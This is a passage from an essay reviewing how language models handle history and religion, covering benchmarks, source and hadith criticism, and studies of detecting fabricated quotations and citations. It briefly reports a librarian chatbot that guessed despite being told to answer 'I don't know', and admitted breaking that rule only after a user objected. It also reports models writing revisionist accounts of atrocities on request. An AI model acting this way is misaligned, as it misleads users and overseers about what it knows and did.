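Trzoss and colleagues read the models' short answers that scored zero, about 8% of the total, and found two recurring faults. One, which they call source decontextualisation, is treating a source as a set of facts about the world rather than as something a person wrote at a particular time for a purpose. Dating the Donation of Constantine to the emperor's own lifetime would be a mistake of this kind. The other, temporal disorientation, is naming the right people or ideas but putting them in the wrong period or order.

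A question from 2025 asked models which of three quoted documents was written first. Both Gemini models and Grok 4 answered correctly every time, GPT-5.4 did so once in three attempts, and the other four models never did. The models that answered wrongly recognised the documents but could not put them in order.

The paper's example of source decontextualisation is less convincing. Six models failed every time on a 2024 question about two extracts from a chronicle, and Trzoss and colleagues object that the models compared the contents of the extracts and ignored the author's context. But candidates had to use the information in both extracts to decide which one *described* later events, so comparing the contents was the right method. The models probably failed because they lacked information about when the events happened.

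### False and revisionist premises

The exam's essays also tested whether models would challenge a false claim. One topic stated that wars with Turkey contributed most to Poland's decline in the seventeenth century. A model writing a good essay would disagree, and might cite the Cossack uprising of 1648 or the Swedish invasion of 1655, which devastated much of the country.

On topics of this kind, GPT-5.4 argued for the false claim in 66.7% of its essays and GPT-4o in 22.2%. Newer models from Anthropic (22.2% against 11.1%) and Google (33.3% against 11.1%) also did worse than older ones. Only xAI's newer model improved, from 33.3% to 11.1%. The percentages are consistent with nine essays per model, so every difference except OpenAI's would be only one or two essays. Still, the results provide no evidence that newer models are less likely to argue for a false claim.

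Essays that took the wrong side averaged 14.68 out of 15, almost the same as the 14.69 average for those that took the right side. A teacher who looked only at the marks could not tell when a model had argued for something historians reject.

Ortu and colleagues studied a more serious kind of false claim, the denial or softening of atrocities and other abuses. They collected 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, nearly all since 1900. For each event, they wrote a factual summary and a "revisionist" one that reflected a distortion by a government or political movement. Historians also use "revisionism" for legitimate reinterpretation in light of new evidence, but the study does not use it in that sense.

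A model then turned each event into two sets of requests in eleven formats, including a plain question, a textbook chapter, a social media post and a memorial speech. The first set was neutral and requested accurate information. The second used the same formats but pushed for the revisionist version, with phrases such as "Write from a patriotic perspective" or a call to defend a country against "false accusations". Five models answered, and three others judged by majority vote whether each answer was closer to the factual summary. The table shows how often the judges decided that an answer was not closer to the factual summary.

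| Model | Neutral requests | Revisionist requests |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

Outright denial was rare in the neutral answers, though their failure rates sound alarming for textbooks and museum labels. The judges rated only 0.8% of GPT-4.1-mini's failed answers and 4.2% of Mistral's as fully revisionist, or roughly 0.1% and 1.3% of all their neutral answers. Omission and euphemism, such as calling a genocide "population displacement", were much more common. Such an answer may contain no false sentence, so a marker who checks each claim separately would pass it.

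Some answers failed because they followed the requested format. The debate format required one paragraph for a disputed claim and one against it, but the marking scale counts this balance as a fault unless the answer says which side is right. Social media posts were limited to 280 characters, which leaves little room to describe a famine. Both formats had high failure rates, while textbook chapters and fact checks had low ones.

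Ortu and colleagues call the results for revisionist requests a "systemic robustness failure". The models wrote propaganda when users asked for it, which matters for misuse but doesn't show that the models were deceived. A user who requests a patriotic speech about Kyshtym knows what kind of text will come back, but one who asks "Which newspaper made up the Kyshtym explosion?" may believe the story is false and need the model to correct that belief. *IslamicLegalBench* tested hidden premises of this kind for Islamic law, but Ortu and colleagues did not.

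The failure rate also varied by country. Under neutral requests, it was 38.4% for Guinea, 12.2% for Russia and the Soviet Union, and 11.4% for Germany, each based on at least 50 events. Iran's rate was 52.7%, but it rests on a single event. Ortu and colleagues suggest that models were trained on fewer good English sources about some countries, and that heavily documented crimes such as the Holocaust have a more consistent factual account online.

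The reference summaries could also contain errors, because no professional historian helped write them or mark the answers. One published entry is titled "Guinea's 1960 'Cultural Revolution'", but its factual summary says President Ahmed Sékou Touré launched the revolution in 1968. The title may just be a typo for "1960s", but a specialist in West African history would have caught it.

### Factual error or defensible interpretation

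A pair of summaries, one true and one false, works for Holocaust denial but works badly for questions on which competent historians disagree. Hauser and colleagues mention that estimates of the Roman Empire's peak population run from 50 million to more than 150 million. A model that answers "about 60 million" has given a defensible estimate, but it is wrong if it implies that historians agree on the number.

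A claim that the emperor Augustus counted 60 million inhabitants would be a factual error. The inscription that lists his achievements gives 4,937,000 citizens for his last census, in 14 CE. Historians have argued for more than a century about whether to interpret that figure as including women and children, which affects their estimates of the population of Roman Italy. A marker should therefore fail an answer that gives the wrong number or misdescribes the census, but accept either interpretation of who was counted.

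Questions of guilt are harder to separate in this way. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026) examines what AI applications write about the killing of Jews, Poles and Ukrainians in Ukraine during the Second World War, including the number of victims and who bears the blame. For comparison, the researchers combined fact-based interpretations by Western and Ukrainian Holocaust experts and left out arguments driven more by ideology. That approach is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which arguments are ideological, and Polish and Ukrainian scholars might decide differently.

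The same study warns about moralising. A chatbot that calls one massacre "monstrous" and another "tragic" may get every fact right and still imply that one group's suffering was worse. A marker who scores only facts would miss this, while one who penalises all moral language would lower a chatbot's score for calling genocide a crime.

### What historians find models useful for

Historians who praise current models tend to use them on sources they already have. In 2024, Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, and several colleagues used commercial models to transcribe English handwriting from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The models got 5.7% to 7% of characters wrong, fewer than specialised software did. When a model then corrected the transcripts, the best error rate fell to 1.8%. In January 2025, Benjamin Breen, a historian at the University of California,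 Santa Cruz, called the leading models "very good historians" after trying them on transcription, translation and interpretation.

Asking a model to transcribe a document is much safer than asking it for sources from memory, because a historian can check the transcript against the image of the page. Some errors will still get through, and a wrong date, such as 1743 for 1748, is harder to notice than a misread word, which often looks odd in its sentence.

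Large archives use other kinds of AI in similar ways. The Arolsen Archives in Germany, which hold information on about 17.5 million people, used AI to index lists of prisoners and transfers that had taken staff a long time to process. In the Dimensions in Testimony project, visitors put questions to a recorded Holocaust survivor, and a program selects the closest reply from the recordings. The program may choose a poor match, but like YouVersion's verse search, it can't misquote its source because it only retrieves existing material.

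Hauser and colleagues propose that models gather data for Seshat and experts review it, despite the models' low scores in their test. This could save time if the model reads a publication and cites the page that supports each entry. If it fills in the entries from memory, the experts would have to look up every one.

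## How specialists recognise a false claim

A scholar checking a quotation or a claim about the past usually starts by finding out whether the cited work exists and whether the passage appears in a critical edition, because these questions are the quickest to settle. The editor of a critical edition has compared the surviving manuscripts and recorded where they differ. It takes longer to judge whether the words and ideas fit the author and the date, to trace who handed the passage down, and to compare the claim with other sources.

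| Check | What a failure shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The cited work exists | The reference is false | The passage may not be in the work |
| A critical edition contains the passage | The surviving text of the work lacks it | Someone else may have written the work |
| Vocabulary and ideas fit | A later hand probably wrote or reworded it | A careful imitator could have written it |
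| Someone is known to have handed it down | Nobody can say how it reached the present | A forger may have supplied the names |
| Other sources agree | The claim conflicts with better evidence | The sources may all depend on one another |

### Source criticism

Historians call this work source criticism. Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos's influential handbook *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898) divides it into external and internal criticism. In external criticism, historians establish who produced a document, when and where, and whether copyists have damaged the text. In internal criticism, they work out what the author meant, and whether the author was honest and in a position to know. They need both because showing that a letter is genuine doesn't rule out lies in it, and even a forgery can mention a real battle.

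Specialists can sometimes recognise a false claim from dates alone. In eleventh-century Baghdad, a document came to light in which Muhammad supposedly exempted the Jews of Khaybar, an oasis he conquered in 628, from the poll tax. The hadith scholar al-Khatib al-Baghdadi declared it a forgery because of two of the witnesses it named. Mu'awiya became a Muslim only in 630, and Sa'd ibn Mu'adh had died in 627. The same check works on any chatbot answer that names people and an event.

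Much of external criticism needs a physical object, and a chatbot's quotation has no parchment, ink or handwriting to examine. Image generators can now imitate the look of all three. El Ganadi compared fake Islamic manuscripts she generated with DALL·E in 2024 and with Gemini in March 2026. Anyone who reads Arabic script could see that DALL·E's letters were malformed. Gemini's pages had stained parchment, ruled lines and marginal notes, and some opened with a correct "In the name of God, the Merciful, the Compassionate". The rest of the text was mostly meaningless strings of letters, but a cataloguer who read only the opening formula could have accepted the page as genuine.

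### Hadith criticism

Muslim scholars developed a discipline for studying who transmitted a saying. In a thirteenth-century textbook that students still use, Ibn al-Salah requires an authentic hadith to have an unbroken chain of transmission (isnad) and narrators who were all upright and accurate. The hadith must also not contradict more reliable reports or have a hidden defect.

To check the isnad, or chain of narrators, a scholar looks up each person in biographical dictionaries, which record dates, travels, teachers, pupils and earlier critics' opinions of the person's memory and honesty. If a narrator was born ten years after the man he quotes died, at least one link is missing. The scholar finds hidden defects by comparing all the versions of a saying. For example, if several pupils of one teacher trace a saying to a Companion of Muhammad and only one traces it to Muhammad himself, that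 one pupil has probably made a mistake.

Hadith critics also judged the text itself. In the fourteenth century, Ibn Qayyim al-Jawziyya listed signs of forgery that a reader can spot without checking the isnad (the chain of transmitters), such as enormous rewards for trivial deeds and predictions of events in particular years.

Modern historians disagree about how much a good isnad (chain of transmitters) proves. Joseph Schacht argued in 1950 that jurists had extended many chains backwards by crediting their own doctrines to earlier and earlier authorities. Harald Motzki responded by comparing both the chains and the wording of different versions of a report. If the versions that share a narrator also share peculiarities of wording, the chain probably records real transmission, at least as far back as that narrator.

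Language models can invent an isnad, the chain of transmitters behind a report, as easily as they can invent a saying. El Ganadi lists invented chains among the recurring faults in models' answers on Quranic commentary. She describes the isnad as, in effect, an "anti-black-box mechanism" because it lets other people inspect how a report reached them. Models are not designed to keep such a record of where their sentences came from.

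An invented chain may consist entirely of real narrators, so specialists have to check whether those narrators handed down that particular saying. They can do this with al-Mizzi's fourteenth-century index to the six main Sunni collections, which arranges hadiths by the Companion who first reported them and then by later narrators. According to a traditional story, scholars in Baghdad tested al-Bukhari on this by having ten men each recite ten hadiths to him with the chains swapped. He replied each time that he did not know the hadith, and then matched all hundred to their correct chains.

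### A worked example

The following example, including the quotation and the search results, is invented. A user asks a chatbot for a line on patience by Augustine, the North African bishop who died in 430. The chatbot replies with "Patience is the workshop in which God turns fear into love" and cites *On Patience*, book 2, chapter 7.

The reference is wrong because Augustine's short treatise *On Patience* (*De patientia*) has only one book. The quotation could still be genuine, since people also miscopy book numbers from their notes.

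The treatise's history shows why quick verdicts are risky. Augustine leaves it out of the *Retractations*, the review of his own writings that he made near the end of his life, and Erasmus concluded from its style that Augustine did not write it. Later editors kept it among Augustine's works because he mentions it in a letter to an official named Darius.

The scholar reads the treatise, which takes about an hour, and then searches a database of Augustine's other works. The chatbot gave the sentence only in English, so the scholar has to guess the Latin. "Love" could be *amor*, *caritas* or *dilectio*, "fear" could be *timor* or *metus*, and "workshop" could be *officina* or *fabrica*. That makes $3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$ combinations, before allowing for word endings or a loose translation. Suppose none of these searches finds anything similar.

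A match alone would not have proved that Augustine wrote the sentence. Jacques-Paul Migne's nineteenth-century edition has an appendix of more than 300 sermons that copyists had wrongly credited to him. A match there would have shown that the sentence was old but probably not his.

**Vocabulary and ideas.** Augustine could have used all of these Latin words, and the idea is close to his own. In a sermon on the First Letter of John, he compares fear to a needle that draws the thread of love in after it and then has to leave. A specialist would notice that fear makes way for love in Augustine's image but becomes love in the chatbot's sentence. This counts only slightly against the sentence, because preachers vary their images. If the line had mentioned "the seven sacraments", the specialist could have rejected it as a quotation, because theologians settled on that number only in the twelfth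 century.

**Transmission.** Prosper of Aquitaine, a younger contemporary of Augustine, compiled a book of extracts from his works, and medieval theologians quoted Augustine constantly. If Prosper had included the sentence that the chatbot attributes to Augustine, it would be attested in Augustine's own century. If it appears in none of these collections and in no printed book, the chatbot is its only known source.

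*On Patience* argues that true patience is a gift from God and grows out of love. In the chatbot's sentence, love grows out of patience instead. This reversal is the best evidence that the line doesn't come from the treatise, and only someone who knew the argument would notice it.

The scholar can therefore fail the reference, but the sentence remains untraced. How much an empty search proves depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that Augustine wrote the sentence, and let $d$ be the probability that the search would find it if he did. Assuming that the search never finds a false quotation in his works, an empty result changes the probability that he wrote it to

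$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

If $p$ is 0.5 and the search would find 95% of genuine quotations, an empty search lowers the probability that the quotation is genuine to about 5%. If the search would find only half of them, the probability falls to 33%. For a complete Quranic verse quoted in Arabic, $d$ is close to 1, so an empty search is almost conclusive. For an English rendering of Augustine, $d$ is lower, partly because most of his sermons are lost. In 1990, François Dolbeau identified 26 sermons, previously unknown or known only in part, in a manuscript in Mainz.

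Finding a quotation's true source is much stronger evidence of misattribution than failing to find it in the supposed author's surviving works. "In essentials unity, in non-essentials liberty, in all things charity" is often attributed to Augustine. Scholars have found the Latin in works of the early seventeenth century, including a 1617 treatise by Marco Antonio de Dominis, a former archbishop of Split. He uses the words in his own voice, as a hope for a divided Church, and cites nobody. He could in theory have been repeating a lost line of Augustine's, but there is no longer any reason to think so, because the saying has a known origin that fits the religious disputes of its time.

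### The Digital Maktaba study

The Digital Maktaba project is building an AI-assisted digital library for the Giorgio La Pira Library in Palermo, which holds books and manuscripts in Arabic script. El Ganadi draws on several years of the project's experiments. The table also includes a related test on hadith by some of the same researchers.

| Model's output | What exposed the error | Who could have noticed |
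|---|---|---|
| Library categories such as "Seerah in Persian" (Seerah, or *sira*, is the biography of Muhammad) | No existing classification has them | A cataloguer of Islamic books |
| Works on *jihad* placed mainly under warfare | The word also means an inner spiritual struggle | A reader who knows both meanings |
| A passage naming Abu Bakr, Umar and Ali, placed under "Christians in *dar al-Islam*" (lands under Muslim rule) | The three men were early Muslim caliphs | Most Muslims |
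| A subject heading partly in Chinese, with an extra level | The library's fixed list has no such heading | Anyone, or a simple program |
| Invented hadith references and wrong hadith numbers | The collection does not contain them as cited | Anyone who looks them up |

Only some of these errors took a specialist to recognise, and a specialist could dispute some of the verdicts. The categories come from El Ganadi, Vigliermo and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Islamic Knowledge and AI*, who gave ChatGPT 78 queries in summer 2023. When they told it that the library held books in Arabic, Persian and Azerbaijani, it suggested a separate biography section for each language. They called the Persian and Azerbaijani sections a likely hallucination. But they had asked for proposals, and an unusual proposal is not a false statement. ChatGPT would have made a false statement if it had claimed that Islamic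 libraries already arrange their books this way.

El Ganadi describes the inner struggle as the more common and more central scholarly meaning of *jihad*. Sufi authors stress it, but the chapters on *jihad* in classical law manuals are mainly about war. A specialist in Islamic law might therefore, depending on the book, accept a classification that El Ganadi rejects.

She also concludes that the model mistook the three caliphs for Christians. That is possible, but a passage about how the caliphs treated their Christian subjects would also belong under that heading. The article does not quote the passage, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right.

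The abstract lists fabricated hadith reports, but the case studies do not reproduce one. The best evidence comes from *Generative AI for Islamic Texts*, by El Ganadi, Aftar and colleagues. They built a chatbot called Bukhari GPT and told it to answer only from *Sahih al-Bukhari*, but it still invented references and misnumbered hadiths. One cause was that the chatbot sometimes failed to open the files containing the collection and used what it had learned in training instead.

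Neither study shows whether fine-tuning removes such errors. El Ganadi and Ruozzi describe the project's librarian chatbot, Amin al-Maktaba, as "fine-tuned", but El Ganadi's later article explains that the team changed only its instructions and the documents it could search. The hadith paper also uses "fine-tunes" for a method that only put worked examples in the prompt. Amin al-Maktaba's instructions told it to reply "I don't know" when it lacked information. It often guessed anyway, and in one recorded case it admitted breaking the rule only after the user objected.

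Searching the collection more reliably did help. The team converted each hadith into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compared these with the user's question and passed on the closest matches. On 50 queries, precision (normally the share of returned results that are right) was 0.65, against 0.42 for Bukhari GPT and 0.38 for ChatGPT-4. These figures need some caution because the paper gives Gemini an impossible combined score of 0.26, which is higher than both numbers it combines (0.20 and 0.23).

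In a separate test, the same system identified every fabricated hadith, while the versions that relied on prompts alone identified 72%. The system reported uncertainty whenever no stored hadith was similar enough to the question. This strict rule also excluded some relevant hadiths whose wording differed slightly, so for this system, too, an empty search was weak evidence of fabrication.

### Why lay readers miss these errors

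Readers who don't make these checks have to judge an answer by how it sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people do this. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 exam or trivia questions each, with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate how likely each answer was to be right. Most of the participants had no special knowledge of the subjects.

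The researchers then calculated how often participants rated a right answer above a wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

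Longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the model, the long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. Participants' score for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", a difference too small to matter.

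On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Doubting the model's answer was not enough to help people who lacked the knowledge to correct it.

The experiment probably exaggerates how much people overrate chatbots in general. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Anyone used to a more accurate chatbot would have expected more correct answers. The choice of questions doesn't explain the effect of length, however, because the same questions appeared with both long and short explanations.

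Religious and historical answers can include more details that make them sound thorough. The constructed line attributed to Augustine came with a title, a book and a chapter, and a longer answer might have included some Latin. These details would probably make a lay reader more confident, but a specialist can check each one.

Participants trusted an answer less when it began "I am not sure". In a simulation that matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, they also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

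### Whether specialists do better

Specialists should be better than lay readers at judging models' answers about religion or history, but no known study has compared the two groups' judgements of the same answers. *ExpertQA* (2023) asked experts for questions from their own work and found that the references in models' answers often failed to support the claims, even though they made the answers look trustworthy. It also notes that experts in the same field can judge a claim differently.

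*DeepFact* (2026) tested how reliable specialists are when they have a lot to check. People with PhD-level knowledge verified claims from long AI-written research reports. Among these claims, the researchers hid some that they already knew to be true or false. They made the false ones by altering real sentences, for example so that a sentence misread its evidence, and chose true ones that were narrow and had explicit citations. The researchers call expert verification unreliable. But when they later revealed the hidden claims, the experts confirmed that these were sound test items. This suggests that many of the experts' mistakes came from fatigue or haste rather than ignorance, and a tired marker would miss an invented chapter number in the same way.

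Knowledge of one field doesn't fully carry over to another. A Latinist who can trace a line of Augustine may do little better than a lay reader with Maimonides, who wrote in Hebrew and Arabic.

In April 1983, the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper, who had written a well-known book on Hitler's last days, vouched for dozens of volumes of Hitler's supposed diaries, partly because there was so much material. Two weeks later, West Germany's Federal Archives announced that the volumes contained materials made after the war. The forger, Konrad Kujau, had copied much of the text from a published collection of Hitler's speeches, so a search for the source would also have exposed the forgery.

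Specialists can also reject a true statement because it is unfamiliar. Tiffany is a medieval form of Theophania, a name parents gave to girls born around Epiphany, but a marker might call it an anachronism in a story set in thirteenth-century France. Erasmus made a similar mistake when he trusted his sense of Augustine's style and rejected *On Patience* as inauthentic. Specialists who mark from memory are more likely to make this error than those who search the sources, although searching takes much longer.

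Specialists may find false claims harder to spot as models improve, because people tend to overlook rare things. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In the Thai legal test, Claude Fable 5.2 invented one citation in 4,940. A specialist reading those citations without looking each one up would probably have missed it.

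## What general tests leave out

Few developers pay specialists to check what their models write about Augustine or Hanafi law. They publish scores on large general tests instead. It is risky to infer from high scores that a model also knows religion and history, as readers tend to do, because these tests contain few specialist questions, often list the right answer among the choices, and usually accept only one answer where traditions differ. Grading covers the conclusion but not the evidence cited for it, and the results are averaged over many fields.

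### Few questions on religion and history

MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020 that many later tests copy, has about 14,000 scored questions in 57 subjects. Only 171 of them (1.2%) are on world religions, so a model that got all of these wrong would lose just 1.2 points overall. Even a separate score for religion would be imprecise. If a model gets 90% of the 171 questions right, the 95% margin of error is

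$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{171}}\approx 4.5\text{ percentage points}$$

Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test from 2025, has about 2,500 questions, and roughly 9% of them cover the humanities and social sciences combined. The historian Dan Cohen says he failed it, and jokes about how often naval battles come up. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reports that the tests developers highlight are presented as measures of broad knowledge but mostly cover science and mathematics.

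IslamicMMLU partly supports the argument that a few questions are enough because a model that is good at one subject is usually good at others. The test has 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic on the Quran, hadith and Sunni law, and the newest Google and OpenAI models did well on all three. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored 72.7% on law, well below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet (81.1%). Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that Opus has trouble comparing schools of law. Opus may also have lost marks for its format, since the test counted any reply other than a single letter as wrong.

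### Choosing an answer and writing one

Part of a multiple-choice score can come from guessing. ALLaM-7B scored 59.5% on IslamicMMLU, or 46% after the adjustment for guessing used with HiST-LLM. IslamicMMLU also had no "I don't know" option.

*From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) presents IslamicFaithQA, a test of 3,810 questions in Arabic and English that models answer in their own words. GPT-4.1 marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question is about when the time for the dawn prayer begins. Qwen3-4B replied that it begins at dawn, but explained dawn as sunrise, which is when the time for that prayer ends. On a multiple-choice test, the model could have picked "dawn" and been marked correct.

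Both tests were run on ALLaM-7B and probably on the same 27-billion-parameter Fanar model, although the two papers give the Fanar model slightly different names. The table shows both models' results in Arabic.

| Model | Multiple choice: correct | Free answers: correct | Free answers: incorrect | Free answers: not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 59.5% | 42.7% | 52.9% | 4.4% |
| Fanar 27B | 54.0% | 48.2% | 21.5% | 30.3% |

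ALLaM beat Fanar on multiple-choice questions but lost to it when the models had to write their own answers. They differed most in how often they were wrong. ALLaM attempted nearly every question and got 45% of its attempts right, while Fanar attempted fewer and got 69% right. A user would be much less likely to get a wrong answer from Fanar, despite its lower multiple-choice score.

The drop in ALLaM's score doesn't measure the effect of the format, because the questions also differed. Bhatia and colleagues took only the hardest questions from sources that graded them by difficulty, and about a quarter of their test is on inheritance law, which often requires arithmetic. GPT-4.1's marks also agreed with human marks only 79% of the time. Researchers would have to ask the same model the same questions in both formats to isolate the effect of format.

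Multiple choice isn't always easier, either. In one IslamicMMLU task, the model received a chapter and verse number and had to pick the matching text. The wrong options included a similar verse from elsewhere and a verse two places away. Some verse numbers were past the end of the chapter, and in those cases the right answer was "No verse at this position". ALLaM scored 31.2% on this task, little better than guessing, although it had quoted 84% of its verses correctly in the IslamicEval test. It could evidently reproduce many verses without being able to match them to their numbers.

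### Letting the model look up verses

Bhatia and colleagues also gave some models access to the text of the Quran, in two ways. In the simpler method, a program found the five verses closest in meaning to the question and added them to the prompt. In the other, the model ran its own searches and read particular verses before it answered.

| Model | Before look-up | Five verses supplied | Model searches for itself |
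|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar 27B | 48.65% | 51.50% | 57.30% |
| Qwen3-4B, after extra training | 30.83% | 38.85% | 48.90% |

These figures are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over Arabic and English. The paper's summary gives Qwen's starting score as 21.85%, but that was before extra training on Islamic texts. The training raised the score by 9 points, and the look-up methods added another 18.

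Fanar gained 13 points in English but only 4 in Arabic. The database contained only the Quran, so it could not provide answers to questions that depend on hadith or later jurists. IslamicMMLU shows the same limit. Fanar-Sadiq, a version of Fanar that retrieves Islamic texts, scored 94.4% on the Quran, compared with 56.9% for the ordinary version, but it scored only 3 points higher on law.

The published results with look-up give only the share of correct answers. Without look-up, Fanar left 30% of the Arabic questions unanswered. If look-up made it attempt more of them, its wrong answers could have increased along with its right ones, as in IslamicEval, where retrieval increased the number of wrong verses Gemma produced.

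### One answer where traditions differ

In 800 of the IslamicMMLU questions, each of the four options is the ruling of a different Sunni school, and the question names no school. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali ruling 35.6% of the time. All its answers were valid rulings, but it would have scored only 35.6% with a Hanbali answer key and an average of 21.5% with keys from the other three schools. Abdelaal and colleagues avoid this problem by using the 800 questions only to measure which schools a model prefers.

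Interpreting such preferences also takes specialist knowledge. The Arabic models leaned towards Hanafi rulings, and the paper suggests that this may reflect texts from the Gulf, where it says Hanafi law predominates. But Saudi Arabia and Qatar are mainly Hanbali, and the Maliki school has deep roots in Kuwait, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. The Hanafi school is strongest in Turkey, Central Asia and South Asia.

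Bhatia and colleagues tried to limit their test to questions with a single answer and left disputed questions for later work. This makes marking simpler but removes the questions on which a model is most likely to present a false consensus.

Disputed answers can still get through. Bhatia and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write questions, and their instructions to it include a sample answer that says a Muslim must repeat the ritual washing after eating camel meat. That is the Hanbali ruling, but the standard position of the other three Sunni schools is that eating camel meat does not require another washing.

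Another question was about the main objective of training oneself to love doing good, and the reference answer was true happiness. One model instead mentioned good habits, better character, rewards and a contribution to society. GPT-4.1 marked this answer wrong, though many Muslims would accept it.

A better solution is to name the school in the question, so that a single answer key is fair. IslamicMMLU has 820 questions of this kind. General tests could do the same for Christianity, for example by asking what the Catholic Church teaches about Communion.

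### The evidence behind an answer

IslamicMMLU accepts only a letter as an answer, so a model never has to name a source. Some reference answers in IslamicFaithQA cite a source, but the marking instructions require only the information the question asked for. An answer with the right ruling and an invented hadith could therefore pass, as long as the hadith didn't contradict the reference answer.

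Grading only the conclusion is reasonable for a question like how many chapters the Quran has. For a disputed date or ruling, readers need the evidence to decide whether to believe the answer. They may also cite the answer's sources elsewhere, so an invented source can do harm even if the conclusion is right.

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also graded the evidence. Historians wrote 400 questions about the examinations that China used for some 1,300 years to select officials, and 10,891 marking criteria, about 27 for each question. The criteria cover areas including definitions, facts, comparison and reasoning from evidence. The table compares the resulting scores with BERTScore, an automatic measure of how closely an answer resembles the reference answer. Both scores have a maximum of 100, and the figures exclude a separate essay task.

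| Model | BERTScore | Score on historians' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, with reasoning | 72.50 | 28.14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.97 | 26.71 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 71.55 | 14.08 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 72.68 | 2.72 |

Llama 4 Scout did slightly better than Qwen on BERTScore but earned almost no marks on the historians' criteria. Qwen was the best at reasoning from evidence but met only 38% of the criteria for that skill. No model met more than 23% of the criteria for bringing together conflicting views and records.

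These low scores mostly reflect what the answers left out. With 27 criteria to meet, a short answer loses marks even if every sentence in it is true. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 12.99 to 26.01 when the prompt asked the same model for a professional answer. Gao and colleagues also deducted marks for serious errors, including hallucinations, but none of these penalties applied to more than 5% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers. The study is therefore stronger evidence that general tests overlook weak historical work than that the leading models often invent history.

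Specialist tests contain errors too. One of the paper's sample tasks dates the 46th year of the Qianlong emperor's reign to 1749, but that year was 1781.

### What averages hide

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost the same average on IslamicMMLU, 86.2% and 86.0%, but Sonnet gets 15% of the questions on Islamic law wrong and Opus gets 27% wrong. A Muslim with a legal question would have good reason to prefer Sonnet, but couldn't tell that from the averages.

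Developers can publish a separate score for each field, as Abdelaal and colleagues do, but a weakness on one task may not show in the field's score. GPT-5.2 scored higher than GPT-4o on IslamicMMLU overall (89.5% against 77.3%) and on its hadith questions (87.8% against 82.0%). But it scored slightly lower on one of the four hadith tasks, grading a report's authenticity (75.8% against 76.7%). Abdelaal and colleagues say this task has the highest practical stakes, because the grade affects whether jurists may base a ruling on the report.

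Some of the apparent errors may be legitimate disagreements, since hadith scholars grade some reports differently. The task is also too easy in one respect. About a quarter of its items use text from Arabic poems in place of fabricated hadiths, and a poem is much easier to spot than a forgery written to sound like Muhammad. If GPT-5.2 recognised every poem, it graded only about 68% of the real hadiths correctly.

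### Why scores fall from one history test to another

*Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (Hutchinson, 2026) compares five tests of models' historical abilities. Hutchinson reports that performance falls sharply as the tests move from contaminated to fresh questions, from Western to global history, and from multiple choice to open answers. A question is contaminated if it was in a model's training data, so the model may remember the answer. Hutchinson concludes that models are good at recognising patterns but can't yet reason historically.

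A fall in scores between two tests supports that conclusion only if the same models took both and the tests were otherwise similar. A partial check is possible with GPT-4o, which took three very different history tests. *On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* introduced one of them, HistBench, which has 414 reviewed questions in 29 languages. Some questions require reading manuscripts or interpreting images.

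| Test | What it contains | GPT-4o's result |
|---|---|---|
| Polish school-leaving examination | Short answers and an essay, from public exam papers | Level with the top 6% of students |
| HiST-LLM | Four-choice questions on more than 600 past societies | 44.7% |
| HistBench | Specialist questions, some with manuscripts or images | 18.6%, with online search |

The results fall sharply even though the model is the same, at least in name. But the change from multiple choice to open answers can't explain the whole pattern, because GPT-4o did far better on the Polish essays and short answers than on HiST-LLM's four-choice questions. Contamination or easier questions could explain the high Polish result. To separate the two, researchers could give a model an exam published after its training ended and use students' marks to adjust for any difference in difficulty.

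It is also uncertain whether models are less accurate on global history than on Western history. On HiST-LLM, GPT-4 Turbo scored slightly lower on Europe than overall, and almost every model tested on the Polish exam did better on world history than on Polish history. The amount of text available in English may matter more than whether a subject is Western.

Even with online search, three models each answered fewer than a fifth of HistBench's 414 questions correctly. GPT-4o answered 77 (18.60%), Grok 3 answered 73 (17.63%) and DeepSeek-R1 answered 62 (14.98%). The researchers then built HistAgent, which gave GPT-4o tools for reading old documents, translating them and searching archives. It answered 118 correctly (28.50%). When it was allowed two attempts at each question, at least one was correct for 36.47% of them, but a user who gets two different answers still has to work out which one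 is right.

All these systems could go online, so the comparison shows what specialist tools add to ordinary search, but not how well GPT-4o would have done from memory. HistAgent also scored 60% on GAIA, a general test for AI assistants, but that score would have been a poor guide to its performance on history. Not every failure on HistBench is a false belief about the past, since a model can also get a question wrong by misreading a manuscript.

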